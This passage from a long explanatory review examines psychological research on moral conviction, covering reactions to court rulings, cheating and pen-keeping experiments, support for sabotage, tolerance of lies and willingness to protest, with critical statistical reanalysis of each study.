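| Ann | Right, in her view | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | Right, in his view | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Cara | Wrong, in her view | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Dan | Wrong, in his view | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The ruling alone determined what each person thought of the outcome. Ann and Cara rated their courts equally before the ruling, but one gave the outcome a 7 and the other gave it a 1. The procedure ratings from before the ruling have a correlation of exactly zero with the outcome ratings. The ruling also raised later ratings of procedure by 1 point or lowered them by 3, and these later ratings have a correlation of 0.89 with the outcome ratings. A researcher who asked only after the ruling would see only this correlation, and could wrongly conclude that a fair procedure makes an outcome seem fair.

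The earlier ratings still predict the later ratings of procedure, with a correlation of 0.45, because Cara remains less critical of her court than Dan is of his. Both sides accept this result, which is compatible with procedure having no influence on what people think of the outcome.

Asking beforehand also has a drawback, because the institution may later do something new, as happened with the raid in the Elián González case. If the court in Cara's state had refused to hear one of the parties, she would have had good reason to lower her rating from 6 to 3, and the numbers would be the same.

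Research on the police has met a similar problem. Many studies have found that people who think the police act fairly also think them legitimate. *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* followed young offenders over time and found that their view of the police's legitimacy depended largely on their earlier view. It concluded that fair treatment was still worthwhile for other reasons, but that it was unclear whether such treatment made young offenders see the police as more legitimate.

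### Experiments that varied the procedure

Experimenters can avoid the problem of timing by measuring people's convictions in advance and then randomly choosing who reads about a fair procedure. Mullen and Nadler did this with the trial of the doctor. In the proper version, the jurors' views on abortion were balanced, the prosecutor obeyed an order not to talk to the press, and the doctor made a closing statement. In the improper version, opponents of the doctor's position on abortion dominated the jury, the prosecutor disparaged him to reporters, and the judge did not let him make a closing statement.

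The students clearly noticed the difference between the trials, rating the proper one at 0.72 on average and the improper one at −1.29 on a scale from −3 to +3. Yet the procedure had no significant effect on how fair they thought the verdict was, how willing they were to accept it or how angry it made them. Students with a pro-choice mandate thought the acquittal was fair and the conviction unfair under either procedure. This supports Skitka and Mullen's view that people with a mandate judge an outcome mainly by whether they think it is right.

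But the procedure had no significant effect on students without a mandate either. The experiment therefore supports the claim that moral conviction "overrides" procedure only in the sense that people with a conviction give the outcome more weight than the procedure. It does not show that conviction makes people care less about procedure than they otherwise would. For that, procedure would have to matter to people without a conviction and matter less to people with one.

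The study may have been too small to detect an effect of procedure, since its 115 students were split into eight groups of only about 14 each. All the flaws in the improper trial also worked against the doctor, so they gave students a reason to doubt a conviction but hardly any reason to doubt an acquittal. Any effect of procedure should therefore have appeared mostly among the students who read about a conviction, which reduced the useful sample further.

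Christopher Bauman and Skitka tested a different kind of fairness in *Moral Disagreement and Procedural Justice* (2009), giving people a chance to speak before an authority allocated resources. People thought it fairer to have a voice, but having one did not make them accept an allocation they thought morally wrong. This fits the reanalysed surveys, in which people with moral convictions could see a procedure as fair without accepting its result.

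*Morality and justice* proposes a "functional pluralism" model that leaves room for both sides of the dispute, in which people judge fairness differently depending on which of their goals is most pressing. They attend to procedure and respectful treatment when they are worried about their standing in a group, and research has found this especially among people of low status. They attend to whether authorities reached the right decision when they have a moral conviction about the issue, when they feel outrage or guilt, or when something threatens their sense of right and wrong. The model seems plausible, but it does little to explain how people judge fairness when they have both concerns, such as a member of a despised minority who is fighting a court case over a moral cause.

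### Replications

In 2008, Mullen and Nadler listed several studies that had found the moral mandate effect. These included the experiments with hypothetical rulings, the surveys on Elián González and assisted suicide, and research on students' reactions to decisions by university officials. In their 2021 review, Skitka and colleagues still counted resistance to procedural solutions among the consequences of moral conviction.

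These studies are conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different issues, people and measures. They make it less likely that the effect depends on one odd scenario. However, they protect less against chance findings than direct replications, which repeat an earlier experiment as closely as possible. When a conceptual replication fails, researchers can attribute the failure to the new issue or questions. Most of the studies also predate the common use of preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data.

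Skitka, Mullen or Bauman worked on every study on the 2008 list, and Bauman's research on university decisions was his doctoral dissertation at Skitka's university. Napier and Tyler, who were outside this small group, reached a partly different conclusion from the data.

A direct replication of the trial of the doctor would need to be larger than the original. The finding that the verdict affected judgments of fairness more among students with a mandate had a p-value of 0.033. If the true effect is as large as the one Mullen and Nadler observed, an exact repeat with 115 students would produce a significant result only a little more than half the time, and an 80% chance would require about 180 students. The result for accepting the verdict was much stronger (p < 0.001), and a repeat of the same size would probably find it again. Researchers would need a still larger sample to test whether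 conviction also makes people care less about procedure, with enough people who oppose abortion to test both sides.

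## 2008–2025: Distrust of courts and breaking of unrelated rules

The dispute over fair procedure was about how people judge a decision, but someone who thinks a ruling unfair may still obey it because it is the law. Between 2008 and 2025, psychologists studied whether people with moral convictions trust a court to decide at all and whether they feel bound by its ruling. They also studied whether an outcome that people think immoral makes them more willing to break unrelated rules.

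### A ruling on assisted suicide

Voters in Oregon twice approved the state's Death with Dignity Act, which allows doctors to help terminally ill patients end their lives. A challenge to the law, Gonzales v. Oregon, reached the US Supreme Court, which had to decide whether the attorney general could settle the matter for every state with a national standard for controlled drugs. According to Pew Research Center's *Oregon's 'Death with Dignity' Law*, the Court ruled in 2006 that federal law did not prohibit Oregon's doctors from prescribing lethal doses.

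Skitka, Bauman and Lytle studied reactions to the case in *Limits on Legitimacy* (2009). The research grant's description, reproduced in the database Grantome, outlines a plan to survey the same national sample more than once, with extra respondents from Oregon. As in the Elián González study, they could therefore compare the influence of people's convictions and of their earlier opinion of the authority.

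Skitka and colleagues report that the strongest predictor of whether people thought the ruling fair and accepted it was their moral conviction about assisted suicide, not their earlier opinion of the Court. Opponents of assisted suicide with strong moral convictions thought the ruling unfair and not binding, even if they had previously thought the Court legitimate. Supporters with strong moral convictions thought the reverse. How much people saw their position as a religious conviction did not explain these results.

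The Supreme Court ruling let doctors in Oregon continue what they were doing and required nothing of ordinary opponents. They could call it "not binding" without having to choose whether to obey it, so that answer may reflect how strongly they disagreed more than whether they would defy the law. People with moral convictions also seem to have judged the case by its practical result, although the justices had decided only who had the power to regulate these prescriptions.

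Even when moral conviction is the strongest predictor of whether people accept a court's decision, the court's perceived legitimacy can matter too. *Losing but Accepting* describes a survey experiment in which people who thought the Supreme Court more legitimate were more willing to accept a decision they did not want. For most Americans, who have had little exposure to the Court, this link was much weaker unless they saw symbols of judicial authority. People who answer a questionnaire at home usually see no such symbols, which may be one reason legitimacy mattered less in the Oregon study. Belief in a court's legitimacy may also lead people to accept a decision they merely dislike but not one they think immoral.

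Hanson, Skitka and Wisneski repeated the Oregon study with the ruling that struck down bans on same-sex marriage. Skitka and colleagues count this as a successful replication, but it was a 2016 conference paper, so it is weaker evidence than a published study with full results. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* followed 1,063 people through five surveys and found that, after the same ruling, they came to see society as more supportive of gay marriage. A court may therefore change what people think others accept, even while opponents reject its ruling.

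### Distrust before the ruling

The Oregon study measured people's reactions to a decision. In *Gut Reactions* (2009), Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka examined whether moral conviction also goes with distrust of a court before it rules. They asked a nationally representative sample of 727 Americans whether they trusted the Supreme Court to make the right decision on assisted suicide. People with stronger moral convictions about the issue trusted the Court less, while more religious people trusted it more.

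Both relationships were small, with standardized coefficients of −0.10 for conviction and 0.11 for religiosity after adjusting for age, education, income, gender and how strongly people supported or opposed assisted suicide. Between two otherwise similar people, the one whose moral conviction was one standard deviation stronger would on average trust the Court less by a tenth of a standard deviation. Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the Elián González survey, in which people with stronger convictions had less trust in the attorney general's office before it acted.

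Many people oppose assisted suicide on religious grounds, so the opposite result for religiosity is further evidence that moral conviction is distinct from religious faith. Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka suggest that religious belief often depends on authorities and rules, which may make religious people more willing to trust authority in general.

The researchers also timed the answers. People who had stronger convictions or were more religious answered the question about trust faster, which the researchers took to mean that the reaction was visceral rather than considered. But people also answer quickly when they have thought about a question before. Someone who nursed a dying parent may have spent months considering who should decide such matters, and could then answer quickly.

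The question's wording is also a problem, because people with a firm view on assisted suicide already have a "right decision" in mind, and their answers will partly reflect how they expect the justices to vote. A supporter of assisted suicide who expects a conservative majority to rule against Oregon could say she doesn't trust the Court to make the right decision and still think it has every right to decide.

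Distrust of a court also need not lead people to use illegitimate means. Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka give the example of Californian groups that opposed same-sex marriage and had just won in an appeals court. The groups feared that a higher court would overturn the decision, so they told their supporters not to trust the courts and campaigned to amend the state constitution, a lawful way to take a question away from judges.

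### Eleven missing pens

Nadler found in 2005 that people who thought a particular law unjust reported more willingness to commit unrelated offences such as petty theft. In their later experiment with the trial of the doctor accused of an unlawful abortion, Mullen and Nadler measured conduct as well as opinions, to test whether a verdict that people thought immoral would affect what they did.

Each student found a pen and an envelope of materials at their seat in a classroom. They read about the trial and the verdict, gave their reactions and completed two unrelated studies. The experimenters then told them to return the pens and envelopes to two labelled boxes in a corner of the room. The experimenters had numbered the pens in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so they could tell afterwards who had kept one.

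Mullen and Nadler published the results as percentages, but the numbers of students follow from these and from the test statistics.

| Verdict | Students with a pro-choice mandate who kept a pen | Students without a mandate who kept a pen |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor convicted | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |
| Doctor acquitted | 0 of 28 (0%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |

The verdict's effect differed significantly between students with and without a mandate (p = 0.018), as Mullen and Nadler had predicted. Students with a mandate kept pens only after the conviction. Mullen and Nadler called this a moral spillover, in which an outcome that violates people's moral standards makes them more likely to break other rules.

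The claim that an immoral verdict led to more pen taking depends on three students who kept their pens. Mullen and Nadler compared the 25% and 4% who kept pens after a conviction with a chi-square test and found p = 0.038, but that test is unreliable with so few missing pens. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives about 0.07. The comparison among students with a mandate, 3 of 12 after a conviction and 0 of 28 after an acquittal, gives stronger evidence, with an exact p-value of about 0.02. If one of the three had returned the pen, that p-value would have been about 0.08.

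Students without a mandate who read that the doctor had been acquitted kept 7 of the 11 missing pens. The theory does not explain why they kept more than students without a mandate who read about a conviction. Overall, students with a mandate kept slightly fewer pens than the others (8% versus 11%), so the experiment provides no evidence that people with moral convictions are generally less honest.

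Keeping a pen is also an ambiguous offence, because some students may have pocketed one without thinking. Students still preoccupied with the verdict might have done this more often. Mullen and Nadler found that angrier students were not significantly more likely to keep a pen, but only 11 pens went missing, so they could easily have missed a real relationship.

In their review, Skitka and colleagues treat the pen taking as evidence, from what people did and not only what they said, that a decision against people's moral convictions can turn them against authorities and the law in general. That is a lot to conclude from such a small act. The pen belonged to the researchers, not the court, and keeping it did nothing for the doctor, so it was not a means to the outcome the students wanted. At most, the experiment suggests that people become a little more careless about other rules after a verdict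 they consider immoral, when they think nobody is watching.

If the true rates after a conviction were 25% and 4%, a larger repeat of the study would need only about 40 students with a mandate and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### A coin toss that nobody could check

Mullen and Nadler's other experiment measured cheating for money, which is harder to do by accident. They recruited 108 people online, aged 18 to 70, and excluded two who were suspicious of the procedure. Some participants wrote about a time when somebody else's immoral act had made them angry. Others wrote about being angry that they couldn't finish a task, or about a typical Tuesday. Everyone then tossed a coin at home and reported the result. Participants who reported tails earned 20 cents for each correct answer in a ten-question quiz, while those who reported heads earned nothing extra.

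If everyone had been honest, about half would have reported tails. Instead, 76% of those who had recalled an immoral act reported tails, compared with 63% of those who had recalled a frustrating task and 60.5% of those who had described a Tuesday. The researchers could not tell who had lied, but they could estimate how many had. If a quarter of a group always reported tails and the rest were honest, about 62.5% of the group would report tails. By the same reasoning, 76% implies that about half of the immoral-act group would report tails whatever the coin showed, compared with about a fifth of the Tuesday group.

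Those estimates are very rough. Only the group that recalled an immoral act differed significantly from 50%, and Mullen and Nadler concluded that this group cheated more than the others. But they tested each group only against chance, not against the other groups. The percentages imply that 19 of 25 people reported tails after recalling an immoral act, 24 of 38 after recalling a frustrating task and 26 of 43 after describing a Tuesday. The first group's rate does not differ significantly from either of the others (p is about 0.28 and 0.19). The effect may be real, but the groups were too small to establish it.

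The coin-toss experiment also did not involve a moral conviction about a disputed issue. Participants recalled somebody behaving badly, which almost anyone can do, and did not have to say how far they saw the matter as one of right and wrong. Such a memory might lead a person to cheat by reminding her that other people break rules, as Mullen and Nadler suggested. They also suggested that people who feel wronged try to make up for it elsewhere, citing a 1975 experiment in which underpaid participants later took more than their share from someone else, especially when they felt anonymous.

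### Punishing a protester

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, studied a similar question with much larger samples. They asked whether people become less willing to obey an authority's other laws after seeing it punish an act they agree with. Participants reported what they would do and had no opportunity to break a rule.

In the basic experiment, 528 Americans read about John, who had protested peacefully in a public park with a megaphone. Half read that he was protesting against government corruption, and half that he was protesting against laws that ban cruelty to animals. In both versions, the local police decided that he deserved a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how legitimate the police were, how far they would obey the police's orders, and how far they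 would improve their behaviour after a penalty.

Alam and Rai varied this design in four more experiments. They introduced a rule closing the park from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. and measured willingness to obey it. They described the police as either fair and transparent or corrupt and biased, first to a general sample and then to people with criminal records. Finally, they replaced the protest with a milder case, in which John handed out leaflets without a permit, either opposing littering or defending people's freedom to litter.

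The table gives average ratings when participants read about the cause most people would support ("agree") and the one most would oppose ("disagree"). The effect size is partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the difference in cause explains.

| Experiment | Participants | Legitimacy: agree / disagree | Effect size | Willingness to obey: agree / disagree | Effect size |
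|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 528 | 3.15 / 4.50 | 0.14 | 4.78 / 5.49 | 0.05 |
| Protest, new park rule | 414 | 2.95 / 4.35 | 0.16 | 5.48 / 5.93 | 0.02 |
| Protest, police reputation varied | 608 | 3.24 / 4.34 | 0.12 | 4.80 / 5.34 | 0.03 |
| The same, people with criminal records | 272 | 2.81 / 4.00 | 0.13 | 4.31 / 5.24 | 0.07 |
| Leaflets, police reputation varied | 517 | 3.36 / 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.60 / 5.12 | 0.03 |

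The result is consistent across the experiments, three of which Alam and Rai had preregistered. Participants thought the police were much less legitimate when the police punished John for a cause most people support. Their willingness to obey the police was also lower, but by much less, and the difference was smallest for the specific park rule. Even the least willing group averaged 4.31, above the middle of the scale.

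The police's reputation for fairness affected how legitimate they seemed (effect sizes of 0.04 to 0.07), but had no significant effect on willingness to obey. Alam and Rai conclude that agreement with the punished act matters more than fair procedure. They acknowledge that the comparison was not quite equal, because changing the cause was a stronger manipulation than changing the police's reputation.

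Alam and Rai also argue that people became less willing to obey because they thought the police less legitimate, but their own results cast some doubt on this. In the experiment with 608 people, a good reputation raised perceived legitimacy by 0.62 points. In their statistical model, each extra point of legitimacy goes with half a point more willingness to obey, so the better reputation should have raised willingness by about 0.3 points, but it had practically no effect on willingness. Perhaps people who think the police legitimate are also more obedient for some other reason, such as a generally favourable view of the police.

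The experiments have no neutral version in which John protests about something participants don't care about, so they can't show whether punishing a good cause lowered the police's standing, punishing a bad one raised it, or both.

Alam and Rai did not measure how far participants saw John's cause as a moral conviction. They chose the leaflets about littering because people were unlikely to have strong moral views on them, yet the effects were almost as large as in the protest experiments. This makes the finding more general, but also suggests that people need no moral conviction to think less of an authority that punishes something they approve of.

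### Refusing wrongful orders

The same independence from authority can be valuable. Skitka and colleagues explain that people usually go along with a majority because they fear ridicule or exclusion, or because they are unsure of the right answer and look to others for it. Moral conviction weakens both reasons, because people with strong convictions lose less by offending people they would rather avoid, and they already feel they know the answer. A clerk with a moral conviction about voting rights may be harder to pressure into removing eligible voters from the register, even if everyone else in the office has agreed to it.

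In the abstract of the lecture *The Social and Political Implications of Moral Conviction*, Skitka (2020) called this protection against malevolent authorities "reassuring", but found it "terrifying" that moral convictions can also motivate violent protest and terrorism.

The evidence that moral conviction helps people refuse wrongful orders is mostly indirect. In the experiment on torturing suspects, some students resisted pressure from other students, but nobody ordered them to do anything. Milgram gave people wrongful orders but did not measure their moral convictions. It is reasonable to expect convictions to help people refuse an order, but only when the order conflicts with those convictions. An official who is morally convinced that his country must expel immigrants would probably carry out a brutal deportation order more enthusiastically than a colleague with no strong view.

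### Principled defiance and loosened constraint

In principled defiance, a person disobeys an authority because one of its rules requires or protects something wrong, but she continues to respect its other rules. Her conviction may also loosen her constraints, making her readier to break rules she would otherwise accept, because her cause seems so important or because she has lost respect for whoever made them.

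Skitka and colleagues begin their review with Greta Thunberg, who missed school in 2018 to protest about climate change outside the Swedish parliament and called it her moral responsibility. She broke the rule openly and gave her reason, which looks like principled defiance. If she had also stopped paying bus fares because the government had failed on climate change, it would look more like loosened constraint. She could give the same answer in both cases if a survey only asked whether she felt bound by the authorities' decisions.

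The Oregon study has this problem. One nurse might refuse to help with an assisted suicide but obey every other law, while another might falsify a patient's records to prevent one. Both could say that the Supreme Court's ruling was unfair and not binding. People's earlier opinion of the Court did not influence how they judged the ruling, but this doesn't distinguish the two nurses either, because people who defy a court on principle may also have respected it before.

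Alam and Rai's park rule comes closer, since it is new and applies to everyone. But John had been protesting in a park, and participants who sympathized with him might have seen the closing hours as a way to restrict further protests. They could also have thought it right to refuse to cooperate with police who had abused their power. Lower willingness to obey therefore fits either interpretation.

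Returning a pen or reporting a coin toss honestly has no such connection to the original wrong, so Mullen and Nadler's experiments are better suited to detecting loosened constraint. But they also provide the weakest evidence. The grant for the Oregon study included a plan to ask people about obeying both related and unrelated laws. That comparison would have been useful in a large sample, because someone acting on principle should usually resist only the related laws. It would not have settled every case, since people sometimes break an unrelated law on principle, for example by refusing to pay taxes to a government fighting a war they think unjust.

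## 2011–2022: Tolerance of lies and of hostile protest

A lie or an act of sabotage can help a cause directly, whereas keeping a researcher's pen did nothing for the doctor on trial. Between 2011 and 2022, psychologists studied whether people with moral convictions are more willing to accept such means. In their 2021 review, Skitka and colleagues cited some of this work to support the strong claim that people are "tolerant of nearly any means, including lying and violence", if these achieve the ends they think right.

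### Support for sabotage

*By any means necessary* (Zaal, Van Laar and colleagues, 2011) examined support for hostile protest among women at Leiden University in the Netherlands. The researchers expected moral conviction to matter mainly for people with a prevention focus, who concentrate on safety and duty and feel failure more strongly than success. People with a promotion focus concentrate on growth and on their hopes. A goal can therefore feel like a necessity to someone with a prevention focus and like an attractive possibility to someone with a promotion focus. Zaal and colleagues reasoned that people who see a goal as necessary will care less about how they reach it.

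*Collective action*, Zaal's doctoral dissertation (2012), describes the two studies in full. In the first, 182 women completed a questionnaire about their focus, then read a report that women earned about 7% less than men for the same work and had fewer chances of promotion. They rated their moral conviction about gender equality on a nine-point scale. They also rated their support for lawful protest, such as joining a campaign group, and for hostile and illegal protest, such as sabotage inside organizations that discriminate.

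Among women with a strong prevention focus, each additional standard deviation of moral conviction was associated with 0.73 points more support for hostile protest and 0.54 points more for lawful protest. Among women with a weak prevention focus, the increases were 0.13 and 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The strength of the women's promotion focus made no difference.

Zaal had not randomly assigned the women's focus, so something else could explain this result. Women who often think about discrimination, for example, might develop a prevention focus and also come to support sabotage. In the second study, he therefore randomly assigned 151 women to write about either what they felt they ought to achieve in their working lives or what they would ideally like to achieve. He also asked how strongly they morally objected to hostile protest.

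As one would expect, among women who wrote about duties and had weak convictions about equality, those with stronger moral objections supported hostile protest less, by about a point for each standard deviation. Among those who wrote about duties but had strong convictions, the difference was less than a tenth of a point. Moral objections and convictions had no detectable effect on support for hostile protest among women who wrote about their ideals.

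Moral conviction was almost unrelated to moral objections (r = −0.03), so the women with strong convictions objected to hostile protest about as much as the others did. But among those with strong convictions who wrote about duties, these objections no longer reduced support for it. This resembles loosened constraint more closely than a student's failure to return a pen does, because these women still considered the means wrong.

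However, the degrees of freedom in Zaal's analysis imply that only about 70 women wrote about duties. The difference between the two writing tasks was significant when Zaal controlled for how important the women thought it was to fight inequality (p = 0.03), but not without those controls (p = 0.08). Researchers usually add controls to check whether an already significant result remains significant. The pattern among the women who wrote about duties was more robust (p = 0.01 without the controls).

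The women's support for hostile protest was also modest. Zaal's graphs of predicted support go no higher than 5, the neutral midpoint of the scale, even for women with strong convictions and a strong prevention focus. Strong conviction seems to have moved these women from clear opposition towards neutrality.

Zaal acknowledged that supporting sabotage is different from taking part in it. People with a prevention focus often avoid risks, so they might approve of sabotage but not take part. He thought they might still do so if they saw no safer way to reach a necessary goal, but he did not test this. He also warned that activists who use moral arguments may unintentionally encourage hostile protest. That is plausible, but neither study varied the arguments the women heard.

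These results may not apply to movements that want to prevent a disaster, including activist groups concerned with AI. The women in the second study wrote about their duties at work, and nobody has shown that thinking about a danger would have the same effect.

### A false story for a good cause

In 2012, the performer Mike Daisey said on American radio that he had seen armed guards, twelve-year-old workers and people whose hands shook from exposure to poisons at a Chinese factory that made Apple products. The programme's producers later found that he had made up several of his facts. According to Science Trends' *Transgressive advocacy*, an account by researchers who later studied such cases, Daisey refused to admit that he had lied and maintained that his story was justified because it made people care about the workers.

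In 2018, Allison Mueller and Skitka published an experiment based on this case. Participants read what they believed was a radio monologue in favour of federal funding for Planned Parenthood, an American organization that provides reproductive health care, including abortions. The researchers then told half of them that fact-checkers had found the monologue true, and the other half that fact-checkers had found it false. Participants rated how justified the speaker was in delivering it and judged the speaker's moral character. The researchers also measured participants' position on the funding and how far that position was a moral conviction.

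The University of Illinois at Chicago reported the results in a news release, *Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*. All groups of participants valued honesty, but people who supported the funding out of moral conviction were more accepting of the false monologue than supporters without that conviction. Opponents of the funding condemned the speaker more, whether the monologue was true or false.

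Supporters with strong convictions could be "more accepting" of the lie than those with weak convictions and still not approve of it. Suppose that supporters rated the speaker from 1 (not at all justified) to 7 (completely justified). Those with strong convictions might give an average of 6 to the true monologue and 3 to the false one, while those with weak convictions gave 5.5 and 2. Those with strong convictions would have rated the lie one point higher, but both groups would still have condemned it. Learning that the monologue was false would also have lowered the speaker's rating by a similar amount in both groups (3 and 3.5 points). If those with strong convictions had given the false monologue a 5, they would have accepted the lie.

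These figures are invented. Neither account of the experiment gives the real averages, so the accounts show the direction of the effect but not its size. Since even strong supporters valued honesty, the lie probably still counted against the speaker. Mueller went further, suggesting that supporters see such lies as "an acceptable and perhaps necessary means" to a moral end. Skitka, more cautious in the same news release, said that people are not comfortable excusing "heinous crimes" for a moral cause but are "comparatively tolerant" of breaches such as lying.

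Some supporters may not have believed that the monologue was false. Someone who is sure that Planned Parenthood deserves funding has a reason to distrust a fact-checker who contradicts its advocate, and could then call the speaker justified without excusing a lie. Others may have thought the speaker was honestly mistaken. Both reactions would show that conviction affects what people believe about a speaker, which is a different problem from tolerance of deceit.

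The accounts also disagree about whether the researchers measured moral conviction before the monologue (Science Trends) or after it (UIC). If they measured it afterwards, people who had just excused the speaker might have reported a stronger conviction to justify doing so. The monologue always favoured the funding, so the experiment could not test whether opponents would excuse a lie for their own side.

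Science Trends suggests that the 2016 presidential election fits the findings, because Donald Trump kept his supporters even though the fact-checking organization PolitiFact rated over 75% of his claims as false to some degree. This is weak evidence, since fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful claims, and the ratings do not show whether voters had moral convictions or even knew about the falsehoods.

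### A registry of Muslims

In *Does crossing a moral line justify collective means?*, Pauls, Shuman and colleagues (2022) studied how people respond when a government does something they think is morally wrong. They expected people to become more willing to join both lawful protest and nonnormative action, meaning protest that breaks society's rules.

Pauls and colleagues ran their first experiment just after Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when it was unclear how far he would carry out his more extreme campaign proposals. After exclusions, the sample was 163 Americans who had not voted for him. Half read an invented news report that he had ordered a registry of all Muslims in the United States. The other half read about a registry of visitors from countries with many terrorist attacks, which the researchers expected to seem a weaker violation of the principle against religious discrimination.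 Participants rated the registry of all Muslims as a much stronger violation, as did the 191 people in a second experiment.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to take part in various protests. Lawful protest included petitions and demonstrations. Nonviolent rule-breaking included blocking streets, crashing a government department's email servers and drowning out politicians' speeches. The violent-action scale combined property damage, such as graffiti and broken windows, with joining a riot and throwing objects at politicians. The table gives average ratings after the weaker and the stronger violation, with effect sizes in standard deviations.

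| Form of action | First experiment: weaker / stronger | Effect size | Second experiment: weaker / stronger | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful protest | 3.60 / 4.58 | 0.55 | 3.53 / 4.72 | 0.64 |
| Nonviolent rule-breaking | 2.57 / 3.06 | 0.31 | 2.51 / 3.22 | 0.49 |
| Violent action | 1.52 / 1.74 | 0.22 | 1.30 / 1.45 | 0.18 |

The stronger violation made people significantly more willing to protest lawfully and to break rules without violence. But the average for nonviolent rule-breaking stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so most of the change was probably from firm to milder unwillingness. Some of these protests are also fairly mild. One item was about registering oneself to make the registry useless, which many people would consider honourable.

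Pauls and colleagues concluded that violence was a near-consistent boundary because neither experiment found a significant effect on it. But the experiments were too small to detect a weak effect reliably. Combining the two results gives a p-value of about 0.06, so there may well be a small effect. In the first experiment, the effect on violent action (0.22) was not much smaller than the significant effect on nonviolent rule-breaking (0.31). The low averages are better evidence of a boundary, since almost everyone rejected violent action after either report.

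A registry of all Muslims would also do more harm than a registry of certain visitors. The experiments therefore can't show whether participants reacted to a moral violation or to a more damaging policy.

Pauls and colleagues varied whether a policy violated people's moral conviction, and found that a violation also strengthened the conviction. In the second experiment, they measured people's moral conviction about religious discrimination two months before presenting the reports. Average conviction rose from 5.38 to 5.88 after the report about the registry of all Muslims, but did not change significantly after the other report. People also identified more strongly with others who opposed the policy. In the researchers' statistical model, this identification explained more of the increase in willingness to break rules than the stronger conviction did.

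A third study used a real event, Trump's June 2017 decision to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement. Among 215 people who supported action on climate change, those who saw the decision as a stronger moral violation were more willing to take part in all three kinds of protest. The link with violent action was weak but significant. Participants could also take easy, lawful action by signing a petition, writing to their senators, donating part of their payment or asking climate organizations for information, but 53% did none of these.

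### What a correlation of 0.36 means

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Agostini and van Zomeren examined collective action, meaning action people take as members of a group to achieve its goals. Across 36 studies with 24,708 people, moral conviction or a sense of moral obligation had an average correlation of r = 0.36 with collective action.

A correlation of 0.36 means that moral conviction and collective action share about 13% of their variation (0.36 squared). The other 87% reflects measurement error and everything else that affects whether people protest. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 62% of people with above-average conviction would also be above average in collective action, compared with about 38% of people with below-average conviction. That difference is substantial for survey research, but identifying activists by their convictions would often produce errors.

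da Costa, Páez and colleagues (2023), in *Social movements and collective behavior*, combined several meta-analyses and found a lower average correlation of 0.29 for moral conviction and threats to morality, which is about 8% of the variation. Their review also describes what Agostini and van Zomeren counted as outcomes. Besides behaviour that people reported, these included attitudes and intentions, so some of the "action" is only what people favoured or said they would do.

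Most of the activism studied is probably lawful. Zaal observed that research on collective action had focused on petitions, peaceful demonstrations and legitimate political movements far more than on vandalism and riots. Skitka and colleagues describe three studies of how much people intended to do about a strike by graduate assistants, a campaign for a faculty union and a compulsory examination for students. Those with stronger moral convictions intended to do more because they felt obliged to, not because they thought they would succeed. This sense of obligation can lead people to attend meetings without making them more willing to damage property.

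An average over mostly lawful protest can't show how strongly conviction is related to illegitimate means. The studies by Pauls and colleagues are more useful here because they measured lawful and unlawful protest in the same people. The table below gives the correlation between moral conviction and willingness to take part in each kind. In the paper's table for the Paris study, the labels for lawful and nonnormative protest appear to be swapped, since the table contradicts the text as printed. The figures below correct this.

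| Study and time when conviction was measured | Lawful protest | Nonviolent rule-breaking | Violent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First registry experiment, after the report | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Second registry experiment, two months before | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Second registry experiment, after the report | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Paris withdrawal, five months before | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Paris withdrawal, after the decision | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

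In every row, conviction is most strongly related to lawful protest and hardly related to violent action. Convictions reported months earlier accounted for 8% and 18% of the variation in lawful protest, but only 2% and 3% in nonviolent rule-breaking and less than half a percent in violent action. These figures may be somewhat low, because the early surveys used a single question and many participants chose answers near the top of the scale. The later correlations are higher, but they may be inflated because people rated their conviction and willingness to protest in the same sitting, just after reading about something that could raise both.

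Among the women at Leiden, by contrast, moral conviction was about as closely related to support for hostile protest (correlations of 0.31 and 0.27) as to support for lawful protest (0.26 and 0.23). This may be because Pauls and colleagues asked people what they themselves would do, while Zaal asked how far the women supported hostile protest, and approving of someone else's sabotage carries no risk of arrest. The women were also judging protest against unfair treatment of their own group, while the Americans were mostly considering action on behalf of others.

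### "Nearly any means"

The evidence contradicts the phrase "tolerant of nearly any means" if it implies not caring which means people use. Mueller and Skitka's participants valued honesty whatever their position. In the registry experiments, people whose moral principles had just been violated were still far more willing to protest lawfully than to break rules, and were least willing to use violence.

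The evidence also does not establish that people positively approve of a wrongful act when it serves their cause, though the phrase could imply this. Neither average support for hostile protest at Leiden nor average willingness to break rules in the registry experiments rose above the neutral point. For lying, the published accounts show that conviction made people condemn a false monologue less, but not that they found it acceptable.

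The studies support the claim that people with moral convictions object less to some illegitimate means than other people do. This is clearest for lying and nonviolent rule-breaking. For sabotage, the difference depends on whether people see their goal as a duty, and the evidence comes from a few hundred students at one university.

The other studies that Skitka and colleagues cite for their claim do not supply the missing evidence. The two 2002 papers concerned official decisions and did not measure whether people would excuse a lie. The 2001 vigilante experiment did not measure whether participants thought the grieving father was right to shoot the defendant. The 2014 paper concerns policy preferences in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

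Skitka's earlier remark that people tolerate lying more readily than serious crimes fits the results better than the sentence in the review does. But all these figures are averages, and an average of 1.45 for violent action can include a few people who are quite willing to break windows, which is enough for a campaign of sabotage.

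## 2014–2026: Support for violence, and how far it leads to action

Almost everyone in the registry experiments rejected violence, but they were Americans reading about a policy in a country at peace. In long armed conflicts, many people support killing for a cause. Before 2014, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and the anthropologist Scott Atran studied such conflicts using the idea of a sacred value, a value that people refuse to trade for material gain. A family might sell an orchard for a high enough price but take any offer for their parents' graves as an insult.

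### Values that people refuse to trade

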